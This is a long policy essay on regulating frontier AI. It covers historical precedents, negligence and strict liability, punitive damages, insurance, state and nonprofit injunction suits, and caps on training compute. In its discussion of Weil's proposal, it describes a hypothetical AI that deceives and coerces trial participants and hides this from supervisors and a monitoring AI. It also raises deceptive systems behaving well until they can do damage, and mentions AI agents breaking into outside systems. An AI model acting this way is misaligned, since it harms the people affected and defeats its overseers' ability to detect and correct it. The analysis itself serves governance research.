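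In practice, zero meant an amount too small to detect. Merrill cites 50 parts per million as the smallest detectable amount in 1958. Twenty years later, laboratories could measure parts per trillion, so the clause, though its wording was unchanged, now covered traces of plastic that seeped into food from its packaging. In 1977 the FDA banned a type of plastic drinks bottle that left less than 10 parts per billion of a suspect chemical in the drink. Manufacturers deliberately added saccharin to drinks at about 400 parts per million, at least 40,000 times as much. The bottle makers offered an improved bottle from which they expected no detectable leakage, but the FDA replied that it could still presume some leakage. In 1979 an appeals court sent the decision back, saying the agency could disregard negligible amounts.

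Congress had already made one exception, in 1962. Farmers could give livestock a cancer-causing drug if a government-approved test detected no residue in the meat. As the Cato Institute's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* points out, every test has a detection limit, so a chemist can never show that meat contains no residue. The choice of test therefore also determined how much of the drug people could eat.

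Officials then tried to read an exception for trivial risks into the Delaney Clause. In 1987 a federal appeals court refused to allow this exception for two dyes, although the FDA put the lifetime cancer risk from one of them at no more than 1 in 19 billion. The court held that Congress meant the rule to be "extraordinarily rigid", and Petrie-Flom Center's *Red Dye No. 3 and the Delaney Clause* (2025) reports that the FDA still reads it that way. Courts also rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's attempt to tolerate negligible risks from pesticides, according to Resources' *Resolving the Delaney Paradox*. Congress changed pesticide law in 1996.

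Colourings remain under the old rule. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3 in food and swallowed medicines "as a matter of law" because high doses had caused cancer in male rats, although it said the dye causes those cancers through a mechanism that does not occur in humans (FDA, 2025). Food manufacturers have until January 2027 to stop using it, and drug manufacturers have until January 2028 (Covington, *FDA Announces Revocation of Authorization*, 2025).

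The clause has bound companies and officials for more than 60 years, but it has become too strict as chemistry has improved. A law against releasing any model that can help someone make a weapon could also become too strict, because better evaluations would find some small amount of help in more and more models. A threshold on training compute becomes too lenient as algorithms improve. In either case the legislature needs a way to revise the rule, and Congress took 38 years to revise the clause for pesticides.

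### Two treaties and their verification

By the late 1950s, fallout from nuclear tests was turning up in milk and in children's teeth. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union all said they wanted to stop testing, but they disagreed about how to check compliance. A government could detect another country's atmospheric tests by sampling the air for radioactive debris, but it could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake using seismographs. American negotiators wanted about seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet government would accept at most three. So the treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

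All three stopped testing in the atmosphere, and fallout declined, although France and China stayed outside the treaty and continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and 1980 respectively. But the United States and the Soviet Union moved their programmes underground, and each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The ban reduced a health hazard and did much less to slow the arms race. In 1974 the two countries agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the agreement took effect only in 1990, after they had negotiated better ways to measure an explosion's size.

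The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans biological agents in types or quantities that peaceful purposes don't justify, but it has no inspectors. Inspection would have been difficult because growing bacteria for vaccines takes much the same equipment as growing them for weapons. The Soviet Union sponsored the treaty with the United States and the United Kingdom, then expanded its weapons programme and hid much of it in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation.

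In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other governments could not prove otherwise. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. The United States destroyed its biological weapons, but President Nixon had renounced them in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, so their destruction is weak evidence that the treaty worked.

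Neither treaty required anyone to measure how dangerous a particular bomb or germ was. The important question was whether other countries could detect a violation, and on this point the history supports the dependence claim. A large AI training run falls between the two cases. Satellite images can show a big data centre, and its electricity use is hard to hide, but neither reveals what the centre is computing.

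The Soviet violation is a closer precedent for an international AI agreement than for a national law, because other countries could not send inspectors to Sverdlovsk without Soviet consent. A government that suspects a domestic company can search its premises, question its employees under oath and prosecute its executives.

### Car emissions and technology-forcing

Engineers could already measure a car's emissions when the Clean Air Act became law on 31 December 1970. They ran the car on rollers through a set driving cycle and weighed the pollutants in its exhaust. But no manufacturer had a car that could meet the Act's limits. The Act required 1975 models to emit 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 models, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides due a year later. Manufacturers who missed the limits faced a penalty of up to $10,000 for each car.

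Lawyers call this technology-forcing regulation because the law demands a result that existing technology can't deliver, so companies have to invent something or stop selling. Congress chose 90 per cent because officials had estimated that cuts of about that size would make the air in the most polluted cities healthy. It deliberately did not base the figure on what the industry thought feasible. It also had reason to distrust the industry's opinion, because in 1969 the Justice Department had accused the major carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls. The carmakers settled without a trial.

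The deadlines slipped repeatedly. The Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) postpone the limits for a year if the technology was not available. Carmakers asked for a postponement in 1972, and the agency refused. In February 1973 a federal appeals court told it to reconsider, partly because the court judged that wrongly refusing a delay could do more harm to the economy than wrongly granting one would do to the air. The EPA then granted the one-year delay but set interim limits. Further postponements followed in 1974, 1975 and 1977. The original hydrocarbon limit finally applied to 1980 models and the carbon monoxide limit to most 1981 models. Congress loosened the limit on nitrogen oxides, and new cars did not have to meet the original one until the mid-1990s.

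Even the interim limits were strict enough that manufacturers fitted most 1975 American cars with catalytic converters, which turn carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water. Lead ruins converters, so the EPA also made large filling stations sell unleaded petrol, which helped to end the use of lead in petrol. Meanwhile, Honda had built an engine that met the original 1975 limits without a converter, which made it harder for American companies to argue that the limits were impossible to meet. Firms that made catalysts also had a commercial reason to tell officials that converters worked.

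The deadline for cutting car emissions is the most direct reply to the argument that AI regulation must wait for better safeguards, because it shows that a legal deadline can speed up the development of safeguards. But such a deadline needs a measurable target. The EPA could measure grams of carbon monoxide per mile, whereas nobody could tell whether developers had obeyed a statute telling them to make their models 90 per cent less likely to contribute to a catastrophe. Lawmakers could instead set a narrower target, such as how often a fixed set of attempts to get around a model's safeguards succeeds. Developers would then have a reason to train for the test. Carmakers have gone further and cheated, even though emissions are much easier to measure. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars carried software that recognised an official emissions test and could switch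 to cleaner running. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on the road.

Repeated postponement might also do more harm with AI. While officials waited for cleaner cars, people breathed smog that the law would otherwise have reduced. This harm was serious, but it accumulated gradually and stopped growing once the cars improved. If a dangerous model is already on the market when its developer asks for another year, the harm might come more suddenly. The carmakers could count on some leniency because the government was never likely to stop the sale of new American cars, and the largest AI companies may end up in a similar position.

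### What made these hazards easier to regulate

Most of these hazards did visible harm. Boilers scalded passengers at the dock, X-rays burned operators' hands, and smog hung over Los Angeles. The exception is the cancer risk that the Delaney clause addressed, since nobody can trace a particular tumour to a particular dye. That clause's benefits are also the hardest to show. Some harms from AI are visible, such as a chatbot's dangerous advice or a break-in by an AI agent. Others, such as a gradual loss of human skill or a weapon designed with a model's help, might be hard to trace to a model.

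The regulators could also keep track of what they regulated. Every steamboat needed a licence from a port official, every car came from one of a small number of manufacturers, and every new additive needed approval. Biological weapons had no comparable point of control, which is much of the reason the treaty against them failed. With AI, officials can count data centres and advanced chips, and they know who the frontier developers are, but they can't count the copies of a model once someone has published or stolen its weights.

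Finally, people had many accidents to learn from. The western rivers alone had some 250 boiler explosions between 1834 and 1860. Congress could pass a weak law in 1838, see it fail, and write a better one 14 years later. More than 1,500 people died in explosions on those rivers in the meantime, but no single explosion threatened the country. Learning from accidents suits AI failures that are frequent and limited in size, but it is a poor plan for a catastrophe that might happen only once. To prevent such a catastrophe, lawmakers would have to learn from near misses or act on a forecast, and the cases offer little evidence about how well that works.

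### The choice of precedents

This handful of cases is not a fair sample of early regulation, even though it includes failures. The 1838 Act had no measurable effect, and the Biological Weapons Convention failed to stop the largest violation. Including them partly answers the objection that the examples were chosen to make early regulation look good. The Delaney clause is at best a mixed success. Advocates could add nuclear liability laws and the moratoria that biologists have imposed on their own research, and opponents could add other examples, but nobody could calculate a success rate from the result.

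All of the cases are also hazards that somebody regulated. Bartrip (1980), in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, criticises historians for studying reforms that succeeded and neglecting those that didn't. His example is factory boilers, which killed many people and led to government inquiries and frequent calls for action. Parliament legislated for passenger steamships and trains, but factory boilers never came under regular state inspection. A list of regulated hazards leaves such cases out. It also leaves out useful products that nobody developed because a law stood in the way, which biases the record in favour of regulation.

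Comparisons within a single case are less vulnerable to the objection because more of the circumstances stay the same. The 1838 and 1852 Acts applied to the same rivers and similar boats, and when Congress passed the second, engineers still disagreed about why boilers burst. The 1852 Act gave inspectors a physical test, a salary and the power to keep an unsafe boat from carrying passengers. The governments that stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere in 1963 kept testing them underground, where rivals could not reliably detect the tests. In both comparisons, the stronger restriction came with a practical way to catch violations, although nobody had first worked out exactly how dangerous the activity was.

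## Liability without agreed safety standards

A lawsuit for damages follows an injury, so nobody has to decide beforehand which AI models are dangerous. The prospect of paying damages also gives developers a reason to take precautions that no official has thought of. Much of the necessary law already exists as tort law, the largely judge-made rules on when one person must compensate another. How much a claim relies on agreed safety standards depends on which tort the injured person invokes.

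### Negligence and the level of care

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken, that the breach caused her injury, and that the law compensates injuries of that kind.

The lack of safety standards matters most for breach. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose a $1 million precaution would have removed a 1 per cent chance of a $500 million accident. The expected harm is $5 million, so the defendant should have taken the precaution. If the chance was 0.1 per cent, the expected harm is $500,000, and the defendant reasonably did nothing. Jurors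 judging how a company trained a neural network don't have these numbers, and can't rely on everyday experience as they could in a traffic case.

A plaintiff can win without an accepted industry standard. In 1928 two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand's court held the owner liable because a radio was cheap and would have brought a storm warning. So a plaintiff might succeed by identifying a precaution that was available and would have worked. A developer that carelessly left an AI agent connected to the internet during a hacking test would be vulnerable to such a claim. The claim would probably fail if no known method could have prevented the model's failure.

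Companies' own safety frameworks could supply part of the missing standard. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish them, although neither law lets injured people sue for a violation. In an ordinary negligence case, many courts would admit a company's breach of its own rules as evidence of carelessness, which gives companies that expect this a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

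### Strict liability and causation

Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it was careful. Courts have long applied this to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. The *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, defines an abnormally dangerous activity as one that is not in common use and that creates a highly significant and foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

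Immature safeguards help the plaintiff here, though they are usually a reason to postpone regulation. If nobody knows how to make a frontier model reliably safe, some risk remains however careful the developer is. The developer could answer that the risk is not highly significant, or that AI is now in common use, so a court would need some evidence of danger. But the court would judge the activity as a whole and would not have to decide how the developer should have trained the model.

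The plaintiff must still prove causation, which can be difficult in cases of misuse. She has to show that the harm would not have happened without the model, and that the connection is close enough for the law to recognise. If a terrorist used a chatbot to plan an attack, the developer would argue that he could have found the same information elsewhere. Guha's group made a similar comparison between chatbots and Wikipedia. A good evaluation of how much the model added would help settle the point, so proving causation depends partly on measurement. Causation should be easier to prove when an AI agent does the damage itself, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, if someone kept the logs.

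The first large test may come from lawsuits over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people. Survivors and victims' families are suing OpenAI because the accused gunman had used ChatGPT. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, reports that in November the company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss several of the suits, arguing that established law does not recognise such claims.

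Some legislatures have tried to make these cases easier to bring. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The U.S. Congress went further in 1838, when it made a steamboat boiler explosion evidence of negligence until the owner proved otherwise.

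The directive also lets a manufacturer escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed this defence. A developer could therefore avoid liability if evaluations were too immature to detect the defect. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have let courts presume that a careless act caused an AI system's harmful output, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

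A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 would have made developers liable to people other than the user when a model did something that would be a tort if a human had done it, regardless of how careful the developer had been. Courts have centuries of experience judging human conduct, so they could apply this rule without technical standards for training. In the US Senate, the AI LEAD Act of September 2025 proposed a federal right to sue over defective AI products. Claims about defective design often require the plaintiff to show that a safer design was feasible, which is difficult when the science is immature.

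### Harm larger than the company

A court cannot collect more than a defendant owns. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in his 1986 paper *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A company that could cause $1 trillion of harm but has only $200 billion to lose will take only as much care as it would to prevent a $200 billion accident, which is too little.

In a hypothetical example, a developer can take no, partial or full precautions against a $1 trillion catastrophe. The table's amounts are in millions of dollars, and its last two columns show what the developer expects to pay if its assets are $200 billion.

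| Precautions | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost to society | Company's cost, strict liability | Company's cost, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.2% | 2,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Partial | 50 | 0.1% | 1,050 | 250 | 250 |
| Full | 200 | 0.05% | 700 | 300 | 200 |

Society does best with full precautions. Under strict liability, the company chooses partial ones, because the extra $150 million would reduce its own expected loss by only $100 million. Under negligence, it chooses full precautions, because a company that meets the required level of care owes nothing if a catastrophe happens anyway. The company would need to have more than $300 billion to lose before strict liability led it to take full precautions, compared with $150 billion under negligence. Negligence keeps this advantage only if courts can tell full precautions from partial ones, whereas strict liability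 doesn't require them to decide how much care is enough.

Even the largest AI developers might be unable to cover the damage from a disaster they caused. In *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, CBS News put the company's expected value at more than $1 trillion. But most of that is investors' estimate of future profits, which would probably vanish after such a disaster, so victims could collect far less. A big enough catastrophe might also leave no working courts to hear their claims.

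### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused an uninsurable one. The company would then pay for the risk it took before a catastrophe happens, while it is still solvent.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human supervisors and a second AI system monitoring it. The drug seriously harms 100 participants, causing each a loss of $100,000, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million.

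The jury then considers what else could have happened. The people who deployed the system presumably thought it was trustworthy, so they could not have been confident that its deception would come to light in a mere clinical trial. Suppose the jury finds that deploying the system created a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm is $2 billion. Weil would award that amount as punitive damages, which gives each participant $20 million on top of the $100,000.

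If the jury puts the chance at 0.02 per cent instead, the total falls to $200 million and each participant's share to $2 million. No existing evaluation can distinguish a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe from a 0.02 per cent chance. Strict liability removes the need to measure how careful the developer was, but to set damages under Weil's proposal, the jury has to measure how dangerous the system was.

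Weil concedes that the problem is formidable but offers two replies. The first is that a jury decides after a particular system has failed in a particular way, so it knows more than a regulator who wrote rules beforehand. The comparison is persuasive, since lawyers can obtain the system's logs and question the engineers under oath. In the clinical trial, such evidence might show how the system evaded its monitor. It would help less in estimating how often similar systems would cause a trillion-dollar disaster. Two honest experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten, a difference worth $1.8 billion in this case.

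His other reply is that every policy to reduce AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk, even if nobody states it. This is true, but some policies need a more precise estimate than others. In the earlier example of 20 AI projects, covering all of them was the best policy whenever a missed project would do more than 12 units of harm. Lawmakers who disagreed about whether the figure was 15 or 50 could still vote for the same law. A jury that follows Weil's formula has to choose a number, and the award is proportional to it. A legislature could avoid this by fixing punitive damages at a multiple of compensation, much as American antitrust law triples damages, but the award would then no longer reflect the catastrophic risk it was proposed to address.

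Existing doctrine is also an obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only against defendants who acted with malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could rarely prove against an AI developer. Weil points out that state courts or legislatures could drop this requirement. They have less control over the size of the award, because the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards much above nine times compensation would satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Weil's example needs a ratio of 200 to 1. At 9 to 1, the participants would get $90 million in punitive damages, less than a twentieth of the expected harm. The Court has let judges consider potential as well as actual harm, so a higher ratio is not impossible.

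The proposal also depends on near misses, or warning shots, and Weil accepts that it works poorly if they are unlikely. A developer deciding whether to deploy a system will weight the award by the chance of having to pay it. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a near miss that someone detects and traces to the system, a $2 billion award adds only $200 million to the expected cost of deployment. A court could multiply the award by ten to compensate, but it would then also have to estimate the probability of a near miss, and a $20 billion award might bankrupt the company. The most dangerous systems might also be the least likely to give a warning, because a capable and deceptive system could behave well until it was able to do serious damage. Weil adds that the cheapest ways to prevent small failures may do little to prevent large ones, though he sees no strong reason to expect either problem.

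### A centrepiece or a gap-filler

Weil was answering an article by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think tort law is useful but should mostly fill gaps until an agency regulates frontier AI directly. By Weil's account, they doubt that tort law can deal with very large harms, and they expect courts to develop doctrine too slowly to keep up with the technology. They also worry that strict liability would discourage innovation, and that some developers would irrationally take the risk however much liability they faced.

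Weil's main argument against giving an agency the leading role is that nobody yet knows what its rules should require. He thinks regulators are good at making companies adopt established safety practices, which companies would probably adopt anyway if they expected to pay for accidents. Regulators are much worse at making companies look for new practices. Strict liability rewards that search because a developer saves money whenever it prevents an accident, whether or not anyone else had thought of the method. Van der Merwe and his colleagues accept that negligence liability would not have this effect.

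Weil answers concerns about innovation by arguing that strict liability discourages a project only if its risks exceed its expected benefits. This argument assumes that the developer can capture most of those benefits. If a new model helps many people who never pay for it, a developer that bears all the risk could abandon a worthwhile project. Weil would address this with grants, tax credits and prizes, which can reward useful projects specifically.

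He largely accepts the objection about speed, and wants legislatures to enact strict liability and punitive damages before the first big case. Companies respond to the liability they expect, so the law could affect their decisions years before anyone won a judgment. Both sides therefore want new legislation, and the remaining dispute is whether to put scarce political effort into an agency or into the rules that courts apply.

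Weil also identifies harms that tort law cannot address. Nobody can sue for damage to an election the way a patient can sue for an injury. He also describes a hypothetical in which Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese developers learn from them, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and its next system hurts someone. No court would hold Meta liable for its contribution, so he thinks open release may need direct regulation. Judgments are also hard to enforce abroad, and even a well-run company may be unable to protect its models from a foreign intelligence service.

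### Insurance and the Price-Anderson Act

The possibility of a court judgment will not much deter a developer that thinks the risk is small. Weil therefore suggests that legislatures require developers to carry liability insurance, and that the required amount increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. The insurer is likely to be more cautious than the developer, and the developer has to pay for the risk, through the premium, as soon as it deploys the model. A developer that can find neither affordable insurance nor enough capital to insure itself can't deploy.

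Officials would need capability evaluations to decide how much insurance to require for a model. They could instead use training compute as a proxy, but it is an imperfect measure of capability. The insurer would also want evaluations to set its price.

Insurers do not yet seem ready for this role. According to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, a review of filings in 49 US states found that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Some of the new AI-specific policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which arguably include every frontier model. Insurers have little history of AI losses to work from, and the technology may change before a policy expires.

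When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, registered to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. It added that it might not get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such a document, so the warning is weak evidence about the probability of a catastrophe, but it is better evidence about the insurance market, in which Anthropic is a customer. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the company's insurance had already failed to cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

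The effect of an insurance requirement would therefore depend on the size of the required policy. If legislators demanded enough insurance for a trillion-dollar catastrophe, no developer could comply, and the requirement would amount to a ban. Developers could probably comply with a $1 billion requirement, but they and their insurers would have no financial reason to worry about larger losses. The market for AI insurance may grow. National Law Review compares it with the market for cyberattack insurance, where companies first relied on general policies, insurers then excluded the risk, and a specialised market eventually developed.

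Nuclear power had the same difficulty in the 1950s. Insurers had no record of reactor accidents and would cover at most $60 million per reactor, so companies hesitated to build. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the U.S. Congress made operators of large reactors buy that cover, promised up to $500 million of public money beyond it, and limited total liability to the sum of the two. Insurers can limit what they might have to pay even when they can't estimate the probability of an accident, which helps explain how this market started without loss data. In 1966 Congress arranged for operators to give up most of their legal defences after a serious accident, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Starting in 1975, Congress largely replaced the public money with a shared fund, to which every reactor owner in the country has to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own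 insurance covers. The total available is now roughly $16 billion.

Weil reports that van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see the Price-Anderson Act, which limits liability for nuclear accidents, as a possible model for AI. He rejects it because the limit leaves the public to bear the cost of the worst accidents. He thinks the limit can be defended for nuclear power, where regulators know how to make plants safe and therefore don't rely on liability to do it. Nobody knows how to write rules that would make AI safe, so he wants developers or their insurers to bear the whole risk.

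The disagreement is partly about what liability is for. Price-Anderson is a sensible way to make sure victims get some money quickly, but a limit on liability weakens the incentive to prevent a disaster. In practice, developers' liability is already limited, since they can't pay more than they own. A shared fund could also improve their incentives, because a company that might have to pay for a competitor's accident has a reason to care how that competitor behaves.

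### Suits to stop development

In late 2026, state officials and campaigners began seeking injunctions (court orders to do something or stop doing it) to restrict AI development itself. An injunction can prevent harm, so it avoids the problem of a bankrupt defendant who cannot pay damages. But the judge has to decide whether the danger justifies the order without the evidence a catastrophe would provide.

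| Suit | Main legal theories | Order sought on development | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman (June 2026; motion of 28 September) | Deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, defective design, public nuisance | No new models without independent third-party safeguards and approval | Motion pending on 12 November |
| Eight states against OpenAI (14 October) | Consumer protection, public nuisance | No self-improving models unless OpenAI shows that they are aligned with human values | Filed separately in eight state courts; no outcome reported by 12 November |
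| Four nonprofits against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division (12 November) | California's Unfair Competition Law, with public nuisance as the underlying wrong | No systems more capable than the companies' best current ones; no AI systems directing AI research on their own | No ruling or response reported by 13 November |

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI after prosecutors reviewed the accused Florida State University gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denies any connection between its products and the shooting. Most of the attorney general's September motion concerns consumer protection. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists six requests, including that OpenAI stop offering ChatGPT to minors in the state and stop misrepresenting its safety. The request for third-party testing of new models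 doesn't specify what to test, so the tester would have to decide what is safe enough.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models three days before the motion and promised to resume only with additional safeguards. If granted, the motion would stop OpenAI from deciding for itself when to resume, but perhaps only within Florida. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* points out that the statute provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state", and OpenAI can train models elsewhere. The company tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back in September, according to Dickerson (2026), *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported that the motion was still pending in mid-November.

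The attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana filed the October suits. According to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*, they accuse OpenAI of telling parents that ChatGPT was safe while the chatbot reinforced users' delusions and coached some users to harm themselves or others. They want civil penalties, damages and changes to the product. The demand about self-improving models may not be in all eight complaints, since Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) attributes it to only some of them.

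Under that demand, the court's order would bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models until it showed that they were aligned with human values, which no accepted test can show. If the court took this condition literally, the order would be a ban of indefinite length. If it accepted whatever evidence OpenAI could produce, the order might restrain very little. The states would still benefit from the wording, because OpenAI would have the burden of proof while the science remained unsettled.

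Courts usually fit an injunction to the wrong the plaintiff has proved, which is a problem for Florida and the eight states. A judge who finds that OpenAI misled parents has good reason to order honest advertising or better protection for children. That finding gives much weaker support for an order about self-improving models, which had no obvious part in the injuries the states describe.

The nonprofits' complaint has less of this problem because it is about dangerous development from the beginning. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. California's Unfair Competition Law lets private plaintiffs seek a court order to stop unlawful or unfair business practices, but not damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call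 unlawful, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, and the release of systems that can escape their developers' control.

The plaintiffs first have to show that they can sue. Since 2004 the statute has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The nonprofits argue that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with AI risks, and California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. The plaintiffs also have to persuade the judge that AI development is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. Courts disagree about how far this tort extends. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product.

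The nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' own statements to prove the danger. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25 per cent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", as well as Anthropic's warning about insurance and recent cases in which AI agents broke into outside systems. Florida uses OpenAI's statements similarly. Such admissions are useful in court because a company can't easily dismiss its own chief executive as an alarmist. But Amodei's figure is an opinion about the whole future of AI, and it does little to help a judge decide whether one company's next model is dangerous. If these suits succeed, executives will also have a reason to stop warning the public.

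According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the order that the nonprofits want would limit each company to the capability of its best system on 12 November, the day of the complaint. Nobody would have to measure danger or alignment, but the court would still need a way to compare models. A new model might be better than the old one at writing software and worse at chemistry, and the parties would then argue about which tests count. The limit would also favour whichever company was ahead that day, and it would not apply to any developer that the nonprofits did not sue.

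## Caps on training compute without hardware verification

A cap on training compute bans training any model with more than a fixed number of operations. A threshold is a number of operations that a developer may exceed if it accepts extra duties. The AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which a developer has to assess and reduce its model's risks and report serious incidents. The developer can also contest the presumption that the model poses a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a cap in the form of a treaty that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit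 that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely.

Thresholds and caps tend to move in opposite directions. A threshold is meant to pick out the few largest models, so its supporters usually want to raise it as ordinary models grow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) predicts that governments will do this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends raising the EU's figure to 10^26. A cap is meant to keep models below some level of ability, so it has to come down as algorithms improve.

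A developer can obey a cap by training a smaller model, but officials need an agreed way to count operations and a way to check the count.

### Counting the operations

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token in the training data, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations. Training therefore costs about 6 operations per parameter per token:

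training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the AI Act's threshold. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula then counts only those parameters.

A developer chooses both numbers before training starts, so it is unlikely to break a cap by accident, but it can't know in advance what the finished model will be able to do. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives this as a reason to limit operations, although it describes limiting abilities directly as preferable.

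An inspector can also estimate a training run's compute from the number of chips and how long they run. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A training run typically gets about 40 per cent of that, or roughly 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Ten thousand H100s would therefore perform about 4 × 10^18 operations per second and reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days.

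To count the operations used in training, the inspector has to know how busy the chips were and which number format they used. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. Scher and colleagues would count the higher of the operations performed and their 16-bit equivalent, so that a developer couldn't lower its total by switching formats.

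Each method can be used to check the other. Suppose a developer declares the 200-billion-parameter model above, but the developer's logs record 10,000 H100s training for 60 days. Those chips could have performed about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly 9 × 10^24 more than the declared model needed, and an auditor can ask what the extra operations were for.

### What belongs in the count

The formula covers a single training run on existing data. Developers also use compute to generate data, to attempt runs they later abandon, and to keep training models after release, and people disagree about how much of this compute to count.

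Synthetic data, meaning training text generated by another model, can greatly increase the total. Suppose an older model with 1 trillion parameters generated a tenth of the 10 trillion tokens. Generating text takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, so this adds 2 × 10^24 operations and brings the total to 1.4 × 10^25. If the older model's training took 1.2 × 10^26 operations and also counts, the total is more than ten times the original figure.

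Heim and Koessler (2024) note in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the AI Act's recitals count the generation of synthetic data towards training compute. The European Commission (2025) later issued guidelines with an annex on estimating compute. When a developer distils a small model from a large one by training it on the large model's outputs, the guidelines add the large model's compute to the small model's total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) also favours counting such teacher models, but would leave out resources that were already openly available. A company that distilled from its own private model would then have to count that model's training compute, but a company that distilled from an openly available model would not. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) has a much broader definition, which counts every computation that could have affected the result,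 tracing back through earlier models until a human made a significant contribution.

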